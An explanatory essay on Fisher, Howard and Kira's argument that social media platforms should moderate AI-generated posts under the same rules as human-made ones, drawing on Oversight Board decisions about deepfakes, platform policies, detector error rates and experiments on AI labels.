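# Jeffrey Howard, Sarah Fisher and Beatriz Kira on moderating AI-generated content

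## The question, the authors and the moral background

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video from patterns learned in large amounts of data. People post this output, called synthetic content, on social media. Some of it is harmful, such as fake recordings that mislead voters and fake nudes that humiliate the people they depict. In *Moderating Synthetic Content*, Fisher, Howard and Kira (2024) ask what social media platforms should do about such posts. They argue that platforms should apply the same content rules to AI-generated and human-made posts, rather than ban synthetic content outright or write special rules for it.

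Howard, Fisher and Kira focus on platforms because they doubt that the companies building AI models can stop harmful output at its source. Anyone with an open-source model can remove its guardrails, the built-in limits on what it will produce, and users keep finding ways around the guardrails on other models. Guardrails also tend to permit fiction, which a user can later pass off as fact. They think developers still have duties, but harmful fakes go viral and do most of their damage on social media.

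### Four cases

Fisher and colleagues begin with four imaginary viral posts, each close to something that happened.

One example is a sentence pasted from a language model, which cites geologists at UC Berkeley for the advice that "you should eat at least one small rock per day". In May 2024 Google's AI Overview, a feature that puts a machine-written summary above the search results, gave people this answer. The Journal (2024) reported that the feature had apparently drawn on an article in *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, which another website had copied. Google admitted in its account of the episode, *AI Overviews*, that the feature needed to get better at handling nonsensical questions and satire. It also complained that people were sharing faked screenshots of dangerous answers, for instance about smoking while pregnant. Someone scrolling past could hardly have told the real answer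 from the faked ones.

Another example is an audio deepfake, released just before an election, in which a politician appears to talk with a journalist about committing electoral fraud. A deepfake is realistic synthetic audio, video or imagery that depicts a person's likeness. A fake of this kind circulated in Slovakia in September 2023.

The third post is a series of non-consensual intimate deepfakes that use the likenesses of a prominent woman in public life and a pornographic actress. The authors have in mind the intimate deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift that drew 47 million views in January 2024.

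The last is an AI-generated image, posted during the conflict in Gaza, that shows explosions over a city forming a Star of David. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET, 2023) read the original as insinuating that all Jews endorse the bombing. Ynet's *AI videos and memes turn antisemitism into viral content for kids* later described 300 AI-generated antisemitic posts that had drawn more than 30 million views, according to the monitoring group CyberWell. CyberWell chose the 300 posts itself, so the figure indicates how widely such posts can spread, but not how common they are.

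The rock advice and the fake recording are dangerous mainly because people may believe them. The intimate deepfakes and the Gaza image can do harm even when everybody knows they are fake, so a policy on misinformation alone would not address that harm.

### The authors

Jeffrey Howard is Professor of Political Philosophy and Public Policy at University College London (UCL), where he directs the Digital Speech Lab, a research group on the governance of online communication. Sarah Fisher is at Cardiff University's School of English, Communication and Philosophy, and Beatriz Kira is at the University of Sussex's School of Law, Politics and Sociology. The three say they played equal roles in developing the arguments.

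In *Governing Democratic Discourse*, the record of the project kept by UKRI, its public funder, Howard reports that he has advised Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, on subjects including hate speech, veiled threats and misinformation. He also reports that Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, cited the Lab's criticism of Meta's rule on manipulated media, and this citation is on the public record.

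Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, has also appointed Howard to its new Online Information Advisory Committee for three years from 1 May 2025 (Ofcom, 2025). The committee advises Ofcom on misinformation and disinformation under the Online Safety Act 2023. Ofcom checks that platforms have adequate systems for dealing with illegal content and with material harmful to children. Neither Ofcom nor the committee is involved in taking down posts.

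### When a speaker does wrong

Content moderation is a platform's enforcement of its rules on what users may post. Ofcom divides it into two stages. A company first sets content standards, which generally forbid illegal material and anything else it considers harmful or undesirable, and then applies them to individual posts at scale. Because these standards also forbid much that is legal, a company needs a justification other than the law for removing a lawful post.

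Fisher and colleagues look for the justification for moderation in the speaker's own duties. A user's post has a presumption in its favour, either because speech does good or because the speaker's autonomy deserves respect. But speakers also have moral duties not to engage in certain kinds of deception, or in certain attacks on individuals, social groups or political institutions. If they breach these duties, whether deliberately, recklessly or negligently, their speech loses its protection and the platform may step in.

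So harm is necessary for removal, but it is not enough. Moderators should act against *wrongful* harm, the kind that someone causes by breaching a moral duty. Suppose a speaker's post sensibly condemns a former president's effort to steal an election, and an unhinged member of the audience then tries to assassinate the former president. The post helped to bring about the attack, but the authors think it would be preposterous to say that the speaker violated a duty by voicing a justified condemnation, so the post should stand. If the speaker had called for the assassination, the platform could rightly have removed the post.

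This standard is hard to apply to millions of posts a day. Howard, Fisher and Kira concede that a system working at that scale can take down some innocent speech and still be justified overall, though they regard the removal of that speech as a real moral loss.

### What platforms owe to others

In *The Ethics of Social Media*, an article in the Journal of Practical Ethics, Howard (2024) argues that platforms must remove certain posts, which is a stronger claim than that they may do so. He bases it on duties that nearly everyone accepts.

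The least demanding duty is to protect others from harm when the burden of doing so is reasonable. Someone who passes a drowning child must help, and a company that learns of a post endangering people's lives or physical safety must act on it. This makes moderation a form of defence, since the platform removes the post to protect its likely victims, not to punish the person who wrote it. The duty supports taking down dangerous posts after someone reports them, but it does not require a company to go looking for them, just as a duty to save drowning children does not require each of us to hire lifeguards.

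Howard argues that a platform is complicit when it gives people a space in which they will foreseeably do wrong and takes no reasonable steps to prevent it. In the same way, a garage company that knows its garage attracts crime but refuses to install proper lighting shares responsibility for the crimes. Howard's notion of complicity is causal. An accomplice wrongly and foreseeably risks contributing to someone else's wrong, but need not share the wrongdoer's aims. An arms dealer who knows what a dictator will do with the weapons is therefore an accomplice, while a taxi driver whose passenger later kills a man in a bar fight is not. The duty to take reasonable steps has limits, because platforms could eliminate their contribution entirely only by closing down, which would be a great loss to the many people who use them well.

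The duty becomes more stringent when a platform amplifies a wrongful post, meaning that its algorithms give the post more visibility than it would get from people following or searching for its author. Howard compares the platform to a vendor who sells a terrorist a larger gun. Amplification can widen the post's audience, and it can also flood particular users' feeds, which makes harassment worse and crowds out replies that might have countered it.

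Some speech becomes harmful only when an algorithm amplifies it. One misguided post about climate change does almost no damage, but an algorithm that gathers thousands of them can produce a flood of falsehoods. If the platform had reason to foresee the flood and the people posting did not, then on Howard's account only the platform has done wrong. Removing the posts looks like the wrong remedy in that case, because none of the speakers has breached a duty and the platform can stop promoting the posts instead.

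### Do private platforms owe their users free speech?

This appeal to respect for speakers assumes that a private company owes them respect, which many people deny. They think freedom of expression is a right against the state, and that a company may host or refuse whatever it likes, perhaps as an exercise of its own free speech, so long as it removes what the law forbids. The company could then take down any post that seemed risky, even if the user had a moral right to publish it.

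The opposing view is that if much of the discussion on which democracy depends takes place on a few social media platforms, their owners plausibly have some duty to uphold users' free speech, and they may moderate only in ways that are consistent with users' rights and duties. Some companies have also accepted such responsibilities voluntarily, most notably Meta, which has committed itself to responsibilities under international human rights law.

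Fisher and colleagues do not argue for this more demanding view. They claim only that their conclusion still holds if the view is true. This strategy is sensible because the permissive view allows one set of rules for all posts. But the permissive view also allows a ban on synthetic content, so anyone who holds it must choose between the two policies on grounds other than users' rights.

Howard's position lies somewhere in between. The philosopher Matthew Kramer holds that the large platforms are public forums, bound by the same principle of neutrality as the state. Howard answers that Facebook would then have to carry pornography, which he finds implausible. Newspapers and television debates matter to public discussion too, and we do not expect them to treat every viewpoint alike. Platforms also cannot imprison anyone. If the reason for stopping governments from banning hate speech is that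 they might abuse their power, that reason may not apply to companies.

### Reducing instead of removing

Removal is the most familiar remedy, but platforms also add labels and fact-checks, and demote posts. Demoting a post means showing it to fewer people and less often. Gillespie (2022), in *Do Not Recommend*, observed that many platforms had quietly begun to demote content they considered not quite bad enough to remove.

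Howard and Kira later wrote a paper on the ethics of demotion for the journal *Law and Philosophy*, and Howard explained its argument in *Remove or Reduce*, an episode of the podcast UCL Uncovering Politics. He distinguishes demotion from ordinary personalised ranking. Netflix stops recommending horror films to people who never watch them, without judging that horror films are bad. When a platform demotes a kind of post, it has judged that kind of post to be bad, and it applies that judgement to everybody.

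Howard argues that demoting posts needs justifying even if nobody has a right to an audience. He asks us to imagine a law that forced platforms to demote all posts promoting Catholicism or supporting the Labour Party. It would be no defence to say that the posts were still online. The host, the political philosopher Emily McTernan, objects that this example depends on the state's involvement, and that a company's choices are much less worrying. Howard accepts the difference in degree, but maintains that the biggest platforms have become too central to public debate to claim that, as private companies, they can do as they please.

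He and Kira take their standard from international human rights law, partly because platforms, activists and the Oversight Board already argue in its terms. It sets five tests for any restriction on speech, and Howard runs through them for posts that deny human-made climate change:

- Legitimacy: the restriction must serve a recognised aim, here the protection of rational debate about the climate from baseless falsehoods.
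- Legality: the company must announce the rule clearly in advance and apply it evenly.
- Suitability: the measure must be capable of achieving its aim. Demotion reduces visibility by definition, so Howard thinks it passes easily.
- Necessity: the measure must not go further than the aim requires. Removal fails, he conjectures, because it is enough to keep the falsehoods from overrunning the debate.
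- Proportionality: the benefits must be sufficient to offset the costs, which include the danger of giving someone a power to abuse.

The third step needs more argument. Howard's aim under legitimacy was to protect rational debate, but under suitability it becomes reducing the visibility of certain posts. Demotion trivially reduces visibility, but whether it protects rational debate is an empirical question, and Howard himself says that the framework needs social science on the actual effects of speech.

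Proportionality matters most for small wrongs. On most platforms a removal also puts a strike on the user's account, and strikes can lead to suspension, which is a harsh penalty for one racially insensitive joke. The damage comes from seeing such jokes constantly, and demotion can reduce how often people see them. Howard makes much the same argument about posts that promote aggressive intermittent fasting.

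Legality raises the question of what users should be told. Some companies have told Howard that publishing a general policy is enough. He thinks people should at least be able to check in their settings whether a particular post received this treatment. *The Democratic Perils of Hidden Moderation* (Blog of the APA, 2025) makes a stronger case for disclosure, arguing that users cannot contest a mistake or change their behaviour if they do not know that the platform has penalised them. Staff can typically already see a post's moderation history, so showing it to the user should take little extra work.

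McTernan's last objection was a dilemma. If demotion is mild, a vulnerable person who looks for the harmful post can still find it. If it is severe, it amounts to a ban, like a regime that lets an author publish a book and then locks the few copies in a bunker. Howard grants much of this. Demotion ranges from a slightly lower place in the feed to disappearance from recommendations and search results, and the more aggressive it is, the closer it comes to removal. A platform that buries a post completely would then seem to need the same justification as it would for removing the post, including that the speaker has done something wrong.

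## The case for one set of rules for human and AI content

If moderators may remove a post because the person who posted it did wrong, it should not matter which software that person used. Someone who posts hateful content breaches the same duty whether they typed it themselves or a chatbot wrote it. Fisher and colleagues develop this argument by comparing two posts that nobody could tell apart.

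### Two identical posts

Suppose a user thinks up the sentence about UC Berkeley geologists and small rocks without any help from AI, and posts it. Another user pastes the same sentence from a chatbot. Neither mentions where it came from. The argument runs:

1. People who do not know where the posts came from will read them in the same way, so the posts will have the same effects.
2. Moderators are concerned with how people interpret a post and with its effects.
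3. So the fact that a chatbot produced one of the posts gives moderators no reason to treat it differently.

The argument leaves open the empirical questions of whether people would take the sentence as advice or as a joke, and how much harm it would do, but the answers will be the same for both posts. Howard, Fisher and Kira reason the same way about their other cases. For instance, fake audio of a politician is just as likely to disrupt an election if someone made it without AI.

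The claim about what concerns moderators is too simple. The authors hold that moderators should act only against wrongful harm, so moderators must also care whether the speaker breached a duty. Two people can post identical words when one is lying and the other sincerely believes what a chatbot told them. But people also sincerely repeat what they read in a newspaper. Whether they breached a duty depends on what they knew and how careful they were, and a rule can take account of that without mentioning AI. The authors similarly say that, with intimate deepfakes, neither the duty the speaker breaches nor the harm to the victim depends on the technology. Once the argument takes account of the speaker's knowledge and care, it works for the pair of posts it describes.

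However, this argument concerns single posts whose source the audience does not know. Rules cover whole classes of posts, so someone might want a special rule for AI content because there is so much of it, even if a human could have made an identical version of every post. Fisher and colleagues accept that generative AI "massively increases the problem", but deny that it creates a new kind of problem.

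### Three criticisms of the platforms' rules

The large platforms had already written special rules for manipulated media, meaning altered or fabricated images, video and audio. Howard, Fisher and Kira examined four sets of these rules in 2024.

Meta's original rule, which it was then replacing, banned misleading AI-generated videos that showed people saying words they had never said. X prohibited "synthetic, manipulated, or out-of-context media" that might deceive people and lead to harm, and said it would lean towards removing borderline content that its other rules might allow. TikTok banned synthetic content that showed fake authoritative sources or crisis events, or that falsely showed public figures in certain contexts. It also banned synthetic likenesses of young people, and of private adults who had not given permission. YouTube banned doctored videos that misled users and might pose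 a serious risk of egregious harm.

Fisher and colleagues argue that platforms should not treat manipulated media differently from other harmful content, and that it should not matter whether AI made the media. They make three criticisms of the rules.

| Platform (rules of 2024) | Arbitrary? | Too narrow? | Unnecessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (original rule) | Yes, harsher on AI content | Yes: only video, only speech, only misleading content | Yes |
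| X | Yes, harsher on AI content | Yes: only misleading content | Yes |
| TikTok | Yes, harsher on AI content | Less so, but it could miss images such as the Gaza one | Yes |
| YouTube | No, same threshold as for other misinformation | Yes: only misleading content | Yes |

The charge of arbitrariness applies best to Meta's old rule. It applies less well to X's rule, which covered "out-of-context media", a category that includes genuine photographs with false captions. X was harsher on misleading pictures and recordings than on misleading text, which is a different distinction from the one between AI and human work.

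Whether a special rule for AI content is too narrow depends on what the rule is for. If it were a platform's only protection against synthetic content, the gaps would be serious, since it would let through intimate deepfakes and hateful images that deceive nobody. But Meta also applied its ordinary rules to AI content, so a harmful post that the special rule missed could still be removed. Howard, Fisher and Kira reply that a platform could close every gap in its AI rules only by duplicating its whole rulebook, which would be pointless because the existing rulebook can cover synthetic content.

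### The altered video of President Biden

The Oversight Board's *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024) concerned a post that showed how odd Meta's original rule was. In October 2022 President Biden went to vote with his adult granddaughter. They exchanged "I Voted" stickers, and he placed one above her chest, where she told him to, and kissed her on the cheek. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a seven-second clip that looped the moment of contact so that he seemed to touch her inappropriately. The caption called him a "sick pedophile". Another user reported the post, which had fewer than 30 views, and Meta left it up.

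The Oversight Board agreed that the post did not break the rule, because AI had not altered the clip and it misrepresented what Biden did, not what he said. The majority also thought the looping was too obvious for viewers to mistake the clip for unedited footage. But Michael McConnell, a co-chair of the Board, said that the policy "makes little sense".

Howard's Digital Speech Lab had submitted a public comment, which the Board cited three times. One citation concerned how blatant an alteration is. Another concerned a drafting error in Meta's published text, which targeted videos that would mislead people into believing AI had made them, when the worry is that people will not realise AI made them. The most important citation supported the view that the rule should not depend on the technique someone used. Almost all the experts and commenters took that view.

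The Oversight Board gave practical reasons as well. Edits made without AI were more common "for now" and not necessarily less misleading, and platforms could not reliably pick out AI content at scale. The point about how common such edits were belongs to early 2024, and it has surely weakened since. The Board recommended that Meta should:

- extend the rule to audio and to fabricated actions, whatever the method of creation or alteration;
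- specify the harms it wanted to prevent, since misleading people is not in itself a legitimate reason to restrict speech;
- stop removing manipulated media that broke no other rule, and label it instead.

A minority would have removed the video, on the ground that false evidence of a serious crime is defamatory and damages elections.

The Board agreed with Fisher and colleagues that AI fakes should not be treated differently from other fakes, but it thought there was a good reason to treat manipulated media as a separate category. Pictures and recordings have a "false veneer of credibility" that written claims lack, and a moderator who asks only whether someone altered a video does not have to judge its message, which lowers the risk of political bias. Fisher and colleagues' comparison of two typed sentences does not answer this point, because both sentences are in the same medium.

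Meta adopted the main changes. Its current rule provides for labelling realistic images, video or audio that have been "digitally created or altered" and carry a particularly high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter. The content no longer has to be made with AI, and the rule covers what people are shown doing as well as what they are shown saying. Meta also requires users to disclose realistic video and audio of this kind, and may penalise them if they do not.

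But the revised rule still depends on technology. A comedian who imitates a politician's voice on the phone, or an actor who plays her in a staged video, could fool just as many voters without any digital alteration. The labels also still refer to AI. "AI Info" marks content that Meta detects as AI-made or that users disclose, "High Risk" marks deceptive digital content, and "High Risk AI" marks deceptive content with reliable signs of AI.

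### The four cases under ordinary rules

Fisher and colleagues then take their four posts through the rules that platforms already apply to everyone.

The rock advice falls under misinformation. Meta removes false claims that are likely to contribute directly to a risk of imminent physical harm, and otherwise relies on milder measures such as fact-checking and demotion. TikTok and YouTube also had general misinformation rules in May 2024, with thresholds of "significant harm" and "serious risk of egregious harm". X had misinformation rules only on specific topics, such as how to vote, so it would probably have allowed the rock advice whether a person or an AI wrote it. Applying the same rules to both therefore doesn't guarantee that the rules are good. Howard, Fisher and Kira accept this. They take no view on the quality of any platform's rules, and claim only that a rule good enough for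 human posts is good enough for AI posts.

The fake recording of a politician discussing electoral fraud is a harder case. Howard, Fisher and Kira suggest that Meta could remove it under its ban on content that interferes with political processes. But the Oversight Board explained in the Biden decision that this ban concerns only interference with voting or a census. It covers false information about how to vote but not about candidates, so the recording seems to fall outside it.

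The Oversight Board's *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan* dealt with a two-minute clip in which two brothers from one of the main parties seemed to be plotting to rig the vote. It circulated less than two weeks before the region's elections in October 2024. A media outlet affiliated with the rival party posted it to a page with about 4 million followers, where it drew about 200,000 views. Meta labelled other copies of the recording but not this one. The Board ordered a "High Risk" label and judged that removal would go further than necessary. It relied on the provision on manipulated media, which would not apply equally to a typed transcript. Howard, Fisher and Kira's claim that existing rules are enough is therefore weakest for the kind of fake that worries people most at elections, unless those rules include one on fabricated recordings.

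The Gaza image is a stronger example. Meta's hate speech rule forbids dehumanising speech and harmful stereotypes about religious groups, and moderators can apply it to an image without knowing how the image was made. Fisher and colleagues think it is debatable whether this image breaks the rule, but the same question would arise for a painting of the scene.

The Oversight Board applied such a rule in *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (September 2026). A Facebook user posted a realistic video in which a Labour councillor in Scotland seemed to welcome refugees "even if they rape our women". The majority ordered its removal as hate speech because it accused refugees as a group of serious sexual crimes. A minority argued that the video attacked the councillor's supposed views, not refugees, and that political speech deserves more protection. The two sides would have had the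 same disagreement about an invented quotation in plain text.

The majority in that decision would not have removed the video as misinformation, and the councillor has less protection from the bullying rule because she is a public figure. If the video had attributed words to her that were false and damaging but not hateful, the majority would only have labelled it.

### Intimate images

On non-consensual intimate deepfakes, Howard, Fisher and Kira could point to a rule on X that explicitly covered images placing someone's face on another person's nude body. They concede that other platforms' rules were less straightforward and would benefit from explicit wording. This concession does little to weaken the case for equal treatment if the new wording merely brings fakes under the same ban as genuine images, as a ban on intimate images "including AI-generated ones" would.

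Meta's experience suggests that the rewording can be harder than that. The Oversight Board's *New Decision Addresses Meta’s Rules on Non-Consensual Deepfake Intimate Images* concerned AI-generated nudes resembling two public figures, one Indian and one American. Meta banned "derogatory sexualized photoshop", and the Board found "photoshop" too narrow for current techniques. It required the removal of both images because a label would not help when much of the harm comes from people sharing and viewing them.

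Meta's separate rule on non-consensual intimate imagery was written for leaked photographs. It applies only if the image is non-commercial and comes from a private setting, the person in it is nude, nearly nude or in a sexual pose or act, and there is some sign that they did not consent to its being shared. A fake has no real setting, and its victim may not know it exists. In October 2025 Meta extended the rule to AI-generated imagery but still required a sign of non-consent.

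The Oversight Board's June 2026 decision *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* shows why that matters. An Instagram user posted an eight-second video of a woman adjusting her dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. A friend of the woman reported it as an AI impersonation. Meta restricted the video to adults but did not remove it, because the woman had not complained and the company had no indication that she was "a real person". She had already closed her account. The Board ordered Meta to remove the video and held that AI-generated impersonation is non-consensual by default. It also asked Meta to treat sexualised AI impersonation of a real person as a sign that consent is missing.

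Howard, Fisher and Kira hold that harm should decide what platforms remove, and that rules should be "blind to creation technologies". This proposal brings these two views into conflict. The wrong is exposing someone sexually without their consent, whether the image is genuine or fabricated, but the fact that AI made the image is evidence that the wrong has occurred. A moderator who ignored that evidence would protect victims less well. The Board acknowledged that presuming a lack of consent may occasionally lead to the removal of an image someone made with consent.

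The authors could accept the presumption if it applied to every fabricated image, including those made with ordinary editing software. The Board's 2024 proposal did this by covering content that was "AI-generated or manipulated". There is also a moral case for distinguishing fabricated images from genuine ones. The Integrity Institute argued in its *Response to Meta's Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation Under Oversight Board Review* that fabricating a person's likeness without permission violates their autonomy, and that this harm is distinct from that of sharing intimate imagery. Fisher and colleagues observe that a deepfake does not involve quite the same breach of trust as genuine footage, but they think the damage to reputation and mental health is severe enough to justify banning both.

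American law now treats AI-generated deepfakes and genuine intimate images alike when they are published without the depicted person's consent, as Fisher and colleagues wanted platforms to do in their own rules. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, as the Oversight Board summarises it, makes it a crime to publish either kind without consent, or to threaten to. Once a platform has been notified, it has 48 hours to take the image down.

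### A separate standard for AI content

In its early decisions after the Biden case, the Oversight Board largely kept to its reasoning from that case. In the Kurdistan case, it doubted that Meta needed separate labels for "High Risk" and "High Risk AI" content. In November 2025, it said that a protest video should stay up with a "High-Risk" label because it had been digitally altered and could deceive people during a significant public event.

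In *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), the Oversight Board took a new direction by calling on Meta to write a separate Community Standard for AI-generated content. During the war of June 2025, a Facebook page posing as a news source had posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings and presented it as live footage from Haifa. The video drew more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, but nobody at Meta reviewed it. The Board found no risk of imminent violence that would justify removal, but ruled that Meta should have applied a "High Risk AI" label.

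The new standard would cover provenance, labelling and disclosure. Although it resembles the AI-specific rulebook that Fisher and colleagues reject, they object mainly to removing posts because of how someone made them, and they commend efforts to label synthetic content. The Board wanted to keep the standard separate from the misinformation rules because much AI content deceives nobody, and users who disclose it should not seem to be admitting wrongdoing. It also repeated that being misleading is not in itself a sufficient reason to restrict speech, so its position on removal had not changed.

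The case also supports their argument because Meta could have removed the page and the video much earlier under rules that have nothing to do with AI. When the Board asked who was behind the page, Meta investigated and disabled three accounts, one for misrepresenting its identity, one for its connection to an already disabled account, and one for artificially inflating engagement. Disabling them also removed the page and the video.

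Some Board members argued that, besides labelling deceptive content of this kind, Meta should demote it or stop recommending it, at least during armed conflicts. In the councillor's case, the majority called for more measures to reduce the spread of deceptive AI content and for heavier penalties on accounts that repeatedly share it.

The Board decided a companion case on the same day. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) describes how someone altered a news interview with a young health campaigner so she seemed to give diet advice while eating junk food. Meta had left the video up because its rule on unwanted manipulated imagery did not cover fabricated actions, a gap much like the one in the Biden case. Constantin's *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (2026) reports that the Board ordered Meta to remove both videos and made nine recommendations.

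The proposals on demotion and penalties are harder to reconcile with technology-neutral rules than the separate standard is. With a label, people learn how a video was made and can judge it for themselves. If Meta demoted a misleading AI video but not an equally misleading written post, the same falsehood would reach fewer people because of how it was made. The Board's point that pictures and recordings are especially credible might justify that difference, but it would equally justify demoting a convincing fake made without AI.

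## The case for special treatment: bans, labels and separate rules

A platform could go further than demoting deceptive AI videos and ban synthetic content altogether. The best argument for a ban is that generative AI may produce so much content, and so much of it harmful, that shutting it all out is the lesser evil, even if many harmless posts are lost. Fisher and colleagues cannot reject this argument on principle, because they already accept some loss of innocent speech. They reply that platforms could not enforce a ban and that it would sacrifice too much valuable expression.

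### Could a platform enforce a ban?

A ban on AI-generated posts can only work as well as the detector used to enforce it. In an invented example, users publish 100 million posts, 5 million of them AI-generated. The platform's detector catches 90% of the AI-generated posts and wrongly flags 2% of the human ones.

- It flags 4.5 million synthetic posts (90% of 5 million).
- It flags 1.9 million human posts (2% of 95 million).
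- That makes 6.4 million flagged posts, about 30% of them human-made.
- It misses 500,000 synthetic posts.

A 2% error rate sounds low, but there are nineteen times as many human posts as synthetic ones, so the mistakes add up.

The result depends heavily on how common synthetic content is. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) cites a June 2025 audit of Instagram and TikTok by the research group AI Forensics, which found AI-generated content in roughly a quarter of the top search results for common hashtags. If a quarter of the 100 million posts were synthetic, the same detector would flag 24 million, and only about 6% of those would be human-made. This helps the case for a ban, since its supporters fear a flood of synthetic content. But the detector would miss 2.5 million synthetic posts.

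Real platforms seem to catch far less than 90%. Rijsbosch and colleagues audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in 2026. They uploaded content from ten popular AI tools, with the standard embedded signals that identify it as AI-made, and the platforms labelled only 61% of the uploads. Experts also identified deepfakes among posts on subjects that carry a risk to society under EU law. These deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views, and the platforms labelled only 33% of them.

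A platform may detect a fake without labelling it, so these figures may understate how good its detector is. But people would have more reason to evade a ban than a label. The figures also cover only the fakes that platforms miss, not the human work they flag by mistake.

Detectors may also protect some people less well than others. Fisher and colleagues cite research in which they performed worse on deepfakes of women.

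### What a ban would cost

Better detectors would remove only the practical objection to a ban. Fisher and colleagues also think a ban would harm the interests that justify free speech. People can use generative AI to express ideas they could not otherwise put into pictures or music, and audiences have an interest in seeing and hearing the results. The tools can also produce accessible summaries of legal documents and political disputes, or help people imagine a better future.

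People could express themselves before generative AI, but that doesn't defeat their claim to use it. They could also do so before social media, and we still think they have a strong claim to use that. Howard, Fisher and Kira say a full defence of these claims would need another article, and they accept that a sufficiently harmful flood of AI-generated content could outweigh them. They call the pessimism behind a ban "premature", which leaves open how bad things would have to get before it was justified.

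### Fisher's case for labels

A labelled post stays up, and people can see how it was made. In *Something AI Should Tell You* (2024), Fisher argues that platforms should enforce a duty to label synthetic content, and bases this argument on two kinds of interest.

We have an interest in believing what is true and disbelieving what is false. People mostly use AI image and audio tools to show things that never happened, and the results look and sound like recordings. A photograph is realistic and broadly accurate, while a drawing may be inaccurate but does not look like a recording. AI images can be both realistic and false, so we are liable to trust them as we would trust photographs. Labelling AI content shows us what to be sceptical of, which helps us keep trusting everything else.

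Fisher admits that this argument is weaker for text, because no form of writing records the world mechanically and chatbots often tell the truth. But chatbots make different mistakes from people. We can often spot a human bullshitter by asking what they stand to gain, but a chatbot that invents a citation has no motive for us to notice. If we know a chatbot wrote the text, we know to check its citations.

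On these grounds, only content that people might take for real needs a label. An image of Liz Truss, the former British prime minister, in a lettuce suit would need one, but an image of a lettuce with her face would not. Fisher suspects that platforms could not make this distinction in practice, and that labelling all synthetic content would be better than labelling none.

Our expressive interest is in recognising when content comes from a human mind. We would probably think less of Picasso's *Guernica* if we learned that AI had made it. If bots wrote a wave of posts calling for proportional representation, we could discount the posts, because bots do not get a say in how a country votes. More speculatively, Fisher worries that unlabelled AI text could weaken the practice of assertion, which depends on most speakers trying to be sincere most of the time.

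Fisher makes an exception for people who paste a chatbot's words into a post as their own. The words then become part of that person's expression, so the expressive argument for a label no longer applies. The epistemic argument still applies, because readers may want to know that the claim about Berkeley geologists came from a chatbot.

Fisher holds that people who write prompts have too little control over the output to count as its sole authors, and that respect for their autonomy does not require us to protect the output in that precise form. Supporters of a ban could draw on this view, but a ban could still silence people. Many who post synthetic content are using it to say something themselves, so the exception for adopted words applies to them. The audience also has an interest in the content, whoever counts as its author.

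### When people know that AI made it

Howard, Fisher and Kira call labelling commendable but "a highly limited solution". Users who want to deceive will not label their posts, and will look for software that leaves no watermark. A labelled post can also still do harm.

Fisher and colleagues return to the fake recording of a politician to show what a label can achieve. Listeners may take the recording as satire if its creator labels it as AI-generated, or as a failed attempt at disinformation if the platform adds the label later. Either way, it may mislead so few people that there is no longer a reason to remove it.

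An intimate deepfake harms its victim even when everyone knows it is fake, so a label does little to help. Howard, Fisher and Kira would ban even labelled ones, since they can think of hardly any good reason to circulate them. Hateful images need more care, since people sometimes share them to condemn them or to expose a model's biases. Platforms already make exceptions for this kind of sharing when the hateful content is human-made.

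Labelling chatbot text might even make people more likely to believe it, because developers train language models to answer many questions correctly. In that case, moderators should look at what the person sharing the text is doing. People who shared the rock advice in May 2024 were mostly making fun of Google. If a chatbot with a better reputation gave less absurd advice, the same kind of post could look like a recommendation.

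This seems to make provenance matter again. Howard, Fisher and Kira want rules that ignore how content was made, yet they would treat the same recording differently once listeners know that AI made it. They answer that a misinformation rule like Meta's already depends on how likely a post is to mislead, which depends partly on what the audience knows. A caption crediting an impressionist would make the same difference to a recording made without AI. This is a good answer for removal decisions, because the rule does not mention AI and the audience's knowledge changes the decision.

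However, it does not cover the duty to label, because human-made posts cannot break a rule that penalises people for failing to disclose AI content. Howard, Fisher and Kira could avoid this problem by requiring labels for all deceptive fabrications. The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs large platforms, comes close to this. It lists prominent markings on such content, whatever technique someone used to make it, among the measures that platforms can take against risks to society. Rijsbosch and colleagues think this could include Photoshop edits and video game footage.

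### Do labels change what people believe?

Whether a label makes a deceptive post harmless is an empirical question, and recent experiments are not encouraging.

In July 2024, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans a message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes (*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, 2025). GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but the researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, others that it was a human policy expert, and the rest nothing about the author.

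On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Nearly 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, yet their support rose about as much as that of people who saw no label, with an estimated difference of 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The label also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. But the word "expert" may have made the AI sound more trustworthy than an ordinary platform label would.

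*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), by contrast, reports an experiment in which AI labels made a nationally representative sample of UK adults rate information as less accurate, though the broader effects were limited. The two results are compatible if people can rate a message as less accurate and still find its arguments persuasive.

Studies of video are more relevant to the fake recording of the politician. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 673 participants in all. The first two used a video of a fictional local official who seemed to admit to taking a bribe, and the third used one of a fictional vegan influencer who seemed to admit to eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that the video was a deepfake. The second experiment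 also tested a general warning that deepfakes exist.

The table gives the share of participants who thought the person was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, deepfake (experiment 2) | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Official, real footage (experiment 2) | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Influencer, deepfake (experiment 3) | 87.5% | not tested | 56.0% |
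| Influencer, real footage (experiment 3) | 83.3% | not tested | 78.9% |

The specific warning helped a good deal, but about half of the people who received it still relied on the deepfake, including many who believed the warning. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who saw the warning agreed that the video was fake, and 28 of those 52 still used it to conclude that the official was guilty. Only 12% of a control group, who saw a version in which noise drowned out the confession, reached that conclusion from the video.

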